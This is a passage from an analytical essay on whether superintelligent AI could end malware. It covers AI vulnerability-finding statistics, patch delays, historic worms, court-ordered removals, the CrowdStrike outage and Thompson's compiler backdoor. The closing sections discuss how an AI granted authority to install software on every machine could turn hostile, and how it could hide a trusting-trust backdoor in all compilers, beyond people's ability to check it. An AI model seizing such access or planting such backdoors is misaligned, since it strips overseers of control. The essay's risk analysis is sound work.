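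Proofs about software also depend on the hardware it runs on. The original proof of seL4 assumed that the processor worked as its manual described and that the compiler and some 600 lines of low-level code were correct. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. But in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which let a program work out other programs' secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor took. Proofs about what a program computes don't cover how long it takes. Engineers can include timing in a proof, but only if chip makers tell them how the chip behaves, and chip makers cannot patch most of a chip after selling it.

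Finally, much malware needs no software flaw, as Cohen's experiments showed. Criminals now use web pages that display a fake error and instructions to fix it by pasting in a command, which installs malware.

A yearly study of data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, gives some idea of how common this is. The 2025 edition covered more than 12,000 breaches and found that about 60 per cent involved a human element, such as someone falling for a trick, giving up a password or making a mistake. Intruders first got in through stolen passwords in 22 per cent of cases, software flaws in 20 per cent and deceptive messages in 16 per cent.

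Removing every flaw would therefore have blocked the first step in about a fifth of those intrusions. The real benefit could be larger, since intruders who get in with a password often then use a flaw to gain more control. It could also be smaller, since attackers who ran out of flaws would put more work into stealing passwords.

Better design can help here too. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's phone or computer. It does not work on a fake website, so a user cannot hand it over there by mistake. A strict list of approved programs would stop the fake invoice viewer, though an attacker could try to deceive whoever maintains the list. If the hospital's scanner accepts only updates signed by its manufacturer, the attacker has to trick someone at the manufacturer instead of the technician.

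## How fast discovered flaws are repaired

While people found flaws slowly, nobody could tell how many the rest of the repair process could handle. The first test came in 2026, when AI made flaws easy to find. If a shortage of skilled searchers had been the main obstacle to repairing them, repairs should have risen about as fast as discoveries.

The most complete public record of how fast discovered flaws are repaired comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can secure their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count of what happens to the ones it finds.

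### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidates (unchecked crashes or suspected flaws) by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these (17 per cent) and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and replied to 3,635. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 flaws, which is 12 per cent of those reported and less than 2 per cent of the candidates.

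The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. More than 4,000 confirmed findings had not led to a report. Some were already known, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting to be reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

Checking candidate flaws is much slower than finding them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that on 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

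The first count dates from 22 May, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved its wording. With further figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it allows a comparison:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
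| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Patches grew proportionally faster than reports, but the number of unrepaired flaws still tripled. The security company Tuskira found roughly 16 reports for every patch in the May figures, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Between May and November, the totals rose by about 21 reports and 3 patches a day, or roughly seven reports for every patch.

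Maintainers may be catching up, but the ratio of patches to reports would have improved somewhat even if they had worked no faster. Patches come after reports, so the ratio is lowest in a programme's first months. Anthropic also removed many duplicates from the November count, which made the growth in reports look smaller.

### Reasons for the low count

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

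Anthropic had offered three explanations in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days it gave maintainers before making a flaw public. Some maintainers had repaired flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first explanation is weaker now, because by 2 November every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had repaired flaws from that count, they would cover only 39 per cent of it, and some surely repaired flaws reported later. That upper limit is approximate, because Anthropic has since discarded duplicates and withdrawn some findings. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) confirms that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline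 without Anthropic making them public.

Silent repairs are harder to measure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 reported on the dashboard. Neither he nor Anthropic explains the difference. Part of it may arise because the ledger withholds a finding's details until the period of secrecy ends. Garrity's search also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so the ledger probably lags behind the repairs.

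Most of the 37,966 candidates never reached a maintainer. Garrity nevertheless compares the 217 fixes with all of them and calls the result "a staggering failure", which is an unfair measure of both the maintainers and the model. He makes a stronger case by comparing the ledger over time. It gained 15 fixes between early September and early November, while more than 1,600 entries turned out to be duplicates.

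Anthropic also has a financial interest in the numbers because it sells the models that find the flaws. To let others check its claims, it publishes a fingerprint of each finding's description before releasing the description itself. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint from the released description and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text. This is a good safeguard against invented discoveries, but it works only after release and cannot show whether a flaw is serious.

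Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94 per cent confirmation rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also prioritised findings that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as real, but only 62 per cent as high or critical.

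### The work between a report and a release

The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, have described what it is like to receive such reports. They had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches a project's code and sends the findings without human review. On 5 November they received 45 reports of security flaws at once.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five findings as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about.

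91 per cent of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a security flaw. This helps explain how Anthropic can report a high success rate while maintainers complain about the reports. The curl team has also recently become stricter about what it counts as a security flaw, which lowers the 11 per cent figure.

Thirteen days after the reports arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems still needed attention. The repairs were quick, but Stenberg questions how much they achieved, because users had never encountered many of the bugs. If the findings stay this trivial, he may reconsider taking part. Other projects might gain more from the service, since curl is among the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind.

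OpenSSL receives fewer reports at a time, but it receives them continuously. Its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months it received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published flaw.

An engineer has to assess each report before any repair can start. Reports that lead to no repair take about as much expert time to assess as the others, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody can exploit a bug is often harder than confirming that somebody can.

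If the first assessment of each report takes four hours, nine reports a month would take 36 hours, or about one working week. Seventy would take 280 hours, which is nearly two full-time jobs, and about 250 of those hours would go on reports that never become published flaws. These totals don't include the time needed to write patches.

Some organisations have responded by discouraging reports of flaws. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* describes how curl stopped paying for them because the money attracted careless and invented claims, many written by AI. Google stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that AI users had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people kept reporting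 the same flaws.

These problems are partly the fault of present AI systems and the people using them. A superintelligence could merge the duplicates, drop the trivial findings and send each maintainer a short, correct report on the most dangerous flaw first, so the overload of 2026 is weak evidence that maintainers would always be overloaded. It more strongly suggests that finding flaws does not by itself make software safe, because a project with a fixed number of experts can repair only a limited number of them.

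Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to repair flaws before it makes them public. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws, down from 90, and 45 days for less serious ones. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic is making the change because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret for months protects users less than it used to.

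That reasoning may be sound even though maintainers are already behind, but it depends on the assumption, which Rescorla questioned, that somebody else would have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic will allow 14 more days when a maintainer is making progress, and it promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a large batch of findings. The shorter deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as the 45 sent to curl.

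### Patches written by AI

AI might also repair flaws in projects that lack people to do it. The American defence research agency DARPA tested this in a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, without human help.

Together they found 54 of the 70 flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average of 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per successful task. Elsewhere DARPA puts the rates at 86 and 68 per cent. These fit the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, which divides the same totals by 63 challenges instead of 70 flaws.

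The systems in the contest patched about four-fifths of the flaws they found, whereas maintainers are known to have patched about an eighth of those that Anthropic reported. The comparison is loose because the two sets of flaws differ. But the systems also avoided much of what takes time in practice, such as waiting for a volunteer with other reports to read, supporting old versions and persuading someone to accept a patch. Writing the patch seems to be a small part of the delay in many cases.

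The teams' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, the older language in which mistakes like the one in the picture software are common. Eighteen flaws are too few to establish a general difference between the languages, and AI systems have become much better programmers since then. Still, much of the world's most important old software is written in C.

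It is also hard to tell whether a patch is right. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked patches by hand after the contest, because a patch can stop the demonstration attack and pass every test but still be wrong. Suppose the researcher's malicious picture is very large, and an AI repairs the picture software by making it reject all large pictures. The attack would fail, and the maintainer's small test pictures would still open. But a smaller malicious picture would get through, and the hospital could no longer open its large, detailed scans.

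The teams could not intervene once the contest began, so a single fault could stop a system completely. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reported advances in finding and patching flaws, but also a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliably whole systems worked.

Experience outside the contest is mixed. Many of the reports that curl received in November came with patches. Stenberg found some of them almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. After an earlier scan, he had said that AI could sometimes produce a patch, but that it was often incomplete and developers had to check and adjust it, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

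A repair to OpenSSH, which people use to control computers remotely, also took two attempts. OpenSSH processed a type of cryptographic key before checking whether the administrator allowed that type, which exposed about 4,500 lines of experimental code to strangers. Anthropic reported this and supplied patches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how the next release moved the check earlier but left two ways around it. Claude found both, and Anthropic and the maintainers closed them in the following release.

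The first repair was incomplete, but the AI that helped with it also found what was missing. If models can keep checking repairs at little cost, an imperfect patch matters less.

Someone who handles flaw reports wrote to a security mailing list that maintainers on their projects were already relying on AI to develop fixes and write the public notices (Openwall, 2026).

AI seems to speed up repairs most where one organisation owns the code. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for this purpose. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws. The figure comes from Anthropic itself and does not measure how serious the flaws were or whether the patches were good. Mozilla's quick repairs to Firefox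 fit this pattern, since its paid staff control the browser's releases.

A superintelligence could presumably write better patches than any of these systems. A volunteer would still have reason to be careful with them, because he has to maintain the code for years and will be blamed if a patch breaks something. A machine-checked proof would settle some of his doubts, but for changes that are harder to specify, he would have to understand the patch himself or decide to trust the AI. If he trusted it, the repair might take minutes, but he would skip the check that caught curl's backwards report.

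### Fixes that miss the released version

A correct patch may be missing from the software people download even after the maintainer accepts it. Many projects keep a main copy of their code for the next version and separate copies of older versions that people still use. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how developers apply security fixes to each of these older copies, which is called backporting, and release repaired versions from them.

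Suppose the picture software's maintainer is working on version 4 while the hospital scanner uses version 3. He repairs the flaw in version 4 and records it as fixed. If he forgets to make the same change to version 3, the scanner's manufacturer can install every official update to that version and still ship the flaw.

In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, says he found many well-known projects where security repairs had not been backported, or copied to older versions. Maintainers generally knew they were repairing a security flaw, and the record of the change often cited the official notice about it. But only they knew which old versions they still supported, and small teams tended to neglect the tools that could have backported the repair automatically. Some had created a label for changes that needed backporting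 and then never used it.

Nisimi says his searches have found thousands of gaps. He has not released the full results, so outsiders cannot check the number or how many of the gaps are dangerous. Anyone, including an attacker, can easily verify a gap in a single project by comparing the repaired code with the unrepaired release, since both are public.

The dashboard describes the 629 patches as fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but Anthropic's glossary requires only that a patch "has landed", which in open-source projects usually means it is in the main copy of the code. If Anthropic counts by the glossary's definition, some of the 629 flaws may still be in the version that users have.

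This delay is one of the easiest in the repair chain for AI to remove. A model could compare every security fix with every supported version and prepare the missing changes. The maintainer would mainly have to say which versions he still supported, and he would then have a new version 3 to offer the scanner's manufacturer. A system far less capable than a superintelligence could do most of this work.

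## How repairs reach machines, and who may install them

A repaired version 3 protects nobody until someone installs it. If malware survived mainly because nobody knew how to stop it, infections should fade soon after a patch comes out. Conficker and WannaCry, two of the best-known worms of the past twenty years, are a fair test of this because both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already repaired.

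### Conficker

Microsoft released the patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the Conficker worm appeared on 21 November. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version of the worm was also spreading through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords, which the patch did not prevent.

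Each day, infected machines checked 250 newly generated web addresses for instructions, and the worm's authors had to register only one of them to send commands. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking the addresses first. The worm's authors briefly regained control of some machines and used them to sell fake antivirus software, but later abandoned the worm.

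After that, nobody was changing Conficker to get round defences, so its later history shows how long malware lasts when the only task left is cleaning infected machines. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year from a peak around the end of 2010. At that rate, it takes about 18 months to halve and almost ten years to fall by 99 per cent. Nearly seven years after the outbreak, DomainTools, a security company, reported more than 700,000 infected internet addresses.

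Owners were not entirely to blame. Conficker switched off Windows' automatic updates and blocked access to security websites, so an infected machine could no longer repair itself, and someone had to notice the problem and fix it.

Several countries, including Germany and Japan, set up centres to warn people through their internet providers and help them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that the Conficker worm declined faster in those countries. So few countries had centres that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and some providers may have ignored a worm that nobody controlled any more. But the infected machines were still open to other attackers. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6 per cent in a day-by-day comparison.

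Software piracy predicted infection much better than the centres did. Infection peaked 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in countries with low piracy and similar technical development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off updates because they fear that Microsoft will disable their copies. A comparison between countries cannot prove that this caused the higher infection, but Asghari and colleagues concluded that security updates should install by default on every machine, including those with unlicensed software.

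### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw on 14 March. The outbreak began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch was released, and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS Digital, which ran the national computer systems of England's health service, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April, before the WannaCry attack, asking hospital trusts to install the patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have patched them. NHS Digital had also inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and all 88 failed, but it had no power to make them improve. WannaCry locked devices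 at 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" that evening. He registered a web address that the worm checked before locking a machine, and the check then made the worm stop.

By Sunday evening, two days after the outbreak, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had the patch. Some may have installed it earlier, but the National Audit Office describes staff working through the weekend to secure machines before Monday. At least some of the previous two months' delay could therefore have been avoided if people had thought the danger was urgent.

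The worm continued to spread after the emergency. In August 2018, 17 months after the patch was released, a variant of WannaCry stopped production at several factories of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Staff had connected a new tool without first scanning it for malware.

In both cases, the knowledge that would have prevented most of the harm was free, and the people who needed it already had it. A superintelligent adviser might still have helped by writing an alert that every trust obeyed.

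### How long owners take now

The American cyber defence agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations have more reason to repair these than any others, so they probably repair them sooner than ordinary flaws.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The other 74 per cent includes flaws that organisations had patched on most but not all of their machines, so it does not mean that three-quarters of machines went unprotected.

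Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case, using data that his company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. In 2025, 35 per cent of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024. About 9 per cent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of closing soon, which is the nearest available figure for patches that owners never install.

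Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, thinks organisations have reached a limit on how fast they can patch. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes him as saying that "patch faster" is no longer an argument because "It's impossible." Verizon compares the limit to the speed of light. Abbasi attributes it to human checking, approvals and the fixed times at which companies allow changes.

This looks too strong given his own totals. Over four years, the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, while the number still open after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. The number that organisations closed within 28 days therefore rose from about 38 million to about 343 million, roughly a ninefold increase. Part of that increase may come from Qualys monitoring more machines, but people clearly handled far more patches than before. Qualys sells the automated repair that Abbasi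 recommends as the solution.

All of this happened before AI systems began finding flaws by the thousand. In the breaches Verizon recorded between November 2024 and October 2025, attackers first got in through a software flaw 31 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent in Verizon's previous report. That made flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords.

### Reasons to wait

Some delay in installing patches is sensible. A patch can stop other software from working, so a careful administrator tries it on a few machines first. Many patches also require a restart, which is trivial on a laptop but may be expensive on a server that handles payments. A chemical plant may run for a year or more between planned shutdowns, and its operators will not stop it for every Windows patch.

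A hospital may not be allowed or able to change the software in its medical equipment. In 2017 some of the health service's MRI scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. The scanners' suppliers managed the software, and trusts could not update it themselves. According to the National Audit Office, suppliers often gave trusts poor support. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the total, but hospitals disconnected other equipment as a precaution and then had trouble sending scans between departments.

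Trusts could have protected the old scanners by isolating them from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to carry results by hand. Firewalls, which filter traffic between networks, would also have kept WannaCry out, even without the patch, if the trusts had set them up properly.

Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. It had always had the skill to repair the system, but had ended free support three years earlier and had little commercial reason to continue.

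A superintelligent adviser could shorten many of these delays, for example by working out how to isolate a scanner while still letting doctors see its images. It could not make a supplier support an old product, or restart a plant if the operators refused. It would also need access to the unusual programs each organisation runs, or it would miss the conflicts that administrators worry about most.

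### Kinds of malware that mostly disappeared

Conficker and WannaCry make malware look almost permanent, but several once-common kinds have nearly vanished. Few of their victims had to do anything.

Boot-sector viruses were among the most common viruses of the late 1980s and early 1990s. When a PC starts, it runs a short program from the beginning of a disk. If someone left an infected floppy disk in the drive overnight, the PC ran the virus in the morning, and the virus then copied itself to the hard disk and to other floppies. These viruses died out without anyone having to clean every floppy. People moved to CDs and email, PC makers set machines to start from the hard disk first, and newer versions of Windows interfered with how the viruses worked. Since 2012 many PCs have also checked that start-up software carries an approved digital signature. It is hard to say how much each change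 contributed, but the viruses would probably have died out just because people stopped using floppies.

Worms that spread on USB drives are a clearer case. A Windows feature called AutoRun could start a program as soon as someone plugged in a drive. It was meant for installing software from CDs, but worms, including later versions of Conficker, used it to copy themselves between machines. Microsoft turned it off for USB drives in Windows 7 and in August 2009 offered the same change to users of older versions as an optional download. In February 2011 Microsoft began sending the change through Windows Update. The company reported that by May, infections by malware that abused AutoRun had fallen 59 per cent on Windows XP and 74 per cent on Windows Vista compared with 2010.

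Each owner had to look for the repair in 2009, but in 2011 the same repair arrived automatically unless the owner had turned updates off. Other things changed in those months too, and the figures are Microsoft's own, but such a large fall so soon after the update is hard to explain without it.

Microsoft took much longer to deal with macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. The first widespread macro virus, Concept, appeared in 1995 and spread when people opened each other's Word files. Office 97 warned users about macros, and Word 2000 by default ran only those with a trusted signature, which helped end self-copying macro viruses. Criminals later revived macros by sending people documents and persuading them to click a button that enabled the macros. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. It paused the change for a few weeks after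 users complained, then resumed it.

The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email attachments fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of other file types, such as compressed archives and shortcuts, rose by nearly 175 per cent. Microsoft's change had made macros much less useful to attackers, and some evidently switched to other methods as soon as it was announced.

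These cases give optimists better evidence than Kurzweil's general claim about an immune system, because they show particular kinds of malware declining after particular changes. They also show that the main obstacle was not a lack of intelligence. Microsoft decided to block macros from the internet twenty-seven years after Concept. Its engineers did not need that long to work out how, but the company had to decide that security was worth inconveniencing people who used macros for legitimate work.

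An adviser could therefore achieve a lot by persuading a few companies instead of millions of owners. If a superintelligence convinced Microsoft, Apple and Google to change the right defaults, most of their customers would receive the changes automatically. This would not help with the hospital's old scanner, machines whose owners had turned off updates, or devices whose makers had gone out of business. Reaching those machines would require somebody to act without their owners' cooperation.

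### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. A week after Blaster appeared, another worm, Welchia, began entering machines through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

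Welchia sent out so many test messages to find new machines that it overloaded networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and took up much of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September it forced the State Department to shut down its visa-checking computer system for several hours.

Much of this damage came from bad engineering, which a superintelligence would presumably have avoided by limiting the number of messages. Two problems would have remained. Welchia restarted machines regardless of what they were being used for, and their owners could not tell a helpful intruder from a harmful one. A hospital that found Welchia on a scanner would have had to take the scanner out of use and investigate.

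### Removal by court order

Governments have since found a more careful way to enter private machines. In early 2021, hackers used zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, to install web shells. These are hidden pages that let an outsider send commands to a server. Microsoft released patches on 2 March. Owners removed the web shells from thousands of machines, according to the law firm Hunton (2021), but the FBI found that hundreds remained at the end of March despite official warnings.

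On 13 April, with a court's permission, the FBI used each remaining web shell to send its server a command that deleted the shell. IAPP's *FBI accessed computers to delete Microsoft Exchange hacks* (2021) reports that the bureau was then trying to notify the owners, so at least some of them learned about it afterwards. The operation was deliberately narrow, and the Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch Exchange and expel the hackers from their networks.

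A later operation removed PlugX, spying software that Chinese state-backed hackers used. French investigators and a security company had found a way to make PlugX delete itself. The Justice Department says the FBI tested the deletion commands to check that they worked without interfering with the computers' normal functions or collecting their contents. It then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* describes a parallel effort in ten countries, which sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 internet addresses under a separate legal framework.

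The FBI has changed settings as well as deleting files. In 2024 it acted against Russian military hackers who had taken over routers (the boxes that connect homes and offices to the internet) that still had their default passwords. The Justice Department says the bureau changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out, and that owners could reverse the change to regain full control.

These operations relied on a judge's permission instead of the owner's consent, and they avoided damage on Welchia's scale by changing very little on each machine. They were also slow. Six weeks passed between the release of the Exchange patches and the removal of the web shells, and the PlugX warrants covered more than four months. A superintelligence could prepare and test the commands in minutes, but the courts would still need time to consider them, and an American warrant does not authorise the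 FBI to clean machines in France.

### One update, 8.5 million crashes

Owners can also consent in advance. Companies that buy security software from CrowdStrike let it update itself, because new malware may spread faster than their own staff can react. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file describing new threats to detect. The file made the software look for a twenty-first value in a list of only twenty, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

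This was the same general kind of memory mistake as the one in the picture software, though it happened by accident. CrowdStrike's checking software, which also had a fault, had approved the file. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many machines could not start properly, so a technician had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

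That is about forty times the number of computers WannaCry infected, though a crash does less harm than ransomware if the data survive. The crash affected less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. Some of CrowdStrike's customers had set their machines to stay a version behind as a precaution, but that setting applied only to program updates, not to files like this one.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to everybody at once. Afterwards it promised to release such files in stages, which greatly limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a system looks after a billion machines and sends out an update that crashes every machine it reaches. If the system starts with one machine in a thousand and waits an hour, it crashes a million and can stop there. The delay does little harm unless a worm is already spreading.

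Staged release works only for faults that appear quickly. It would miss one that appeared only when the accounts department closed its books in December. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than CrowdStrike, but it might also send out many more updates. If one update in 100,000 had a serious fault that no test caught, and the system sent out 100 a day, it would send out a faulty update about once every three years, potentially to every machine it looked after. People repairing their own machines make far more mistakes, but rarely all the same one at the same time.

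### Authority over the world's machines

These cases suggest that the speed of malware's decline would depend at least as much on a superintelligence's authority as on its intelligence. As an adviser, it could find flaws, write patches and persuade the largest makers to improve their defaults, but some old and neglected machines would stay infected for years, as they did with Conficker. If it could also install software on any connected machine, it could remove known malware, patch what could be patched and isolate the rest, and most ordinary malware might disappear within weeks. Even then, criminals could trick people into handing over money or passwords, and the superintelligence could not reach machines that were switched off or disconnected.

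That authority would be dangerous because a system that can install a patch on every machine can also install anything else. If it were hostile, it would not need to find a flaw or write a worm, because it would already have access. Demski's objection to Buterin is that the defences might come from the AI that people need defending against. That objection is even stronger here, because the AI would also control the machines people would use to resist it. An obedient system would carry much the same risk if a government or a criminal gained control of it.

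The authority can be limited. The law could let a system delete known malware but not read files, or require every change to be reversible, as the FBI's change to the routers was. Hospitals could block a scanner from restarting while a patient was inside. Several independent systems could each maintain some of the machines, so that one error or betrayal would not affect them all. Each limit would leave some malware in place for longer, and people would have to decide how much they would accept in exchange for these protections.

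### Who built the tools

Owners may not be able to make sure that code from a powerful system is safe just by reading it before they install it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to hide a secret entrance in a program whose source code, the text that programmers write and read, contains no trace of it.

The trick is to alter the compiler that translates the program, roughly as follows:

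1. Change the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change it again so that whenever it translates a new copy of the compiler, it adds both of these changes to the copy.
3. Translate the altered compiler once, install the result, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of the password program and the compiler now looks harmless. But the installed compiler still puts the secret password into every new password program and the trick into every new compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick could go into other tools that handle programs, or even into the hardware.

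Attackers have since done something similar. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian spies had broken into SolarWinds, a company whose software manages other organisations' networks. When SolarWinds compiled its product, the spies' malware on a company machine replaced one source file with an altered version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update, so customers who followed security experts' advice to update promptly received the spies' code. As many as 18,000 customers installed the update.

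The computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed how to detect Thompson's trick using a second compiler written by somebody else. An investigator uses the second compiler to translate the first one's source code, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the first compiler has not been tampered with, the final product should match it digit for digit. A difference suggests that one of the tools has added something, provided that the translation always gives the same output for the same input.

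A proof that the compiled program matches its source code can also remove the need to trust a compiler, as later work on seL4 did for some processors. People still have to trust the proof checker and the machine it runs on. Wheeler's method has a similar limit, because it fails if both compilers contain the same trick. If one superintelligence had written or updated all the world's software, it could have put the trick in both. To check its work, people would need at least one compiler and one computer that it had never touched, and it could not protect that computer from malware without touching it.

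## What happens when attackers have the same intelligence

A superintelligence able to repair the world's machines could also attack them, and not everyone who has one will be a defender. If criminals and hospitals both had one, malware would not necessarily stay at about its current level, because attackers and defenders have different tasks. An attacker needs only one way into one machine, while defenders have to find each flaw, repair it and get the repair onto every machine that has it.

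The same gain in intelligence can therefore help one side more than the other. Suppose criminals take 30 days to turn a published security notice into an attack. A hospital takes 60 days to install the patch on a scanner, with 20 days spent on testing and planning and 40 spent waiting for a date when the scanner can be shut down. The scanner is open to attack for 30 days. If AI makes the criminals' work and the hospital's testing and planning ten times faster, the criminals need 3 days and the hospital needs 42, so the scanner is open to attack for 39 days. If the hospital could also avoid the wait, it would finish in 2 days, before the criminals.

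The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that people also use the phrase for how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. The balance can shift towards attackers by one of these measures and towards defenders by another. For example, AI could make attacks ten times cheaper while better backups cut the damage from each one by 99%.

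### More effort on both sides

Writers on war have often described the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes when both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and of software flaws, the extra spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

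They compare it to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so extending it to the whole border much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany's plan of attack in 1940 exploited the gap.

Flaws behave in a similar way if a program has a finite number of them. When neither side searches much, they mostly find different flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is still open. Once the defender has found almost all of them, the attacker has few left to use, however hard it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe write the number of zero-days that the attacker can expect to hold as

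*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of flaws in the program, *A* and *D* are the numbers that the attacker's and defender's efforts would find, and "min" means the smaller of two numbers. The first part is what the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed.

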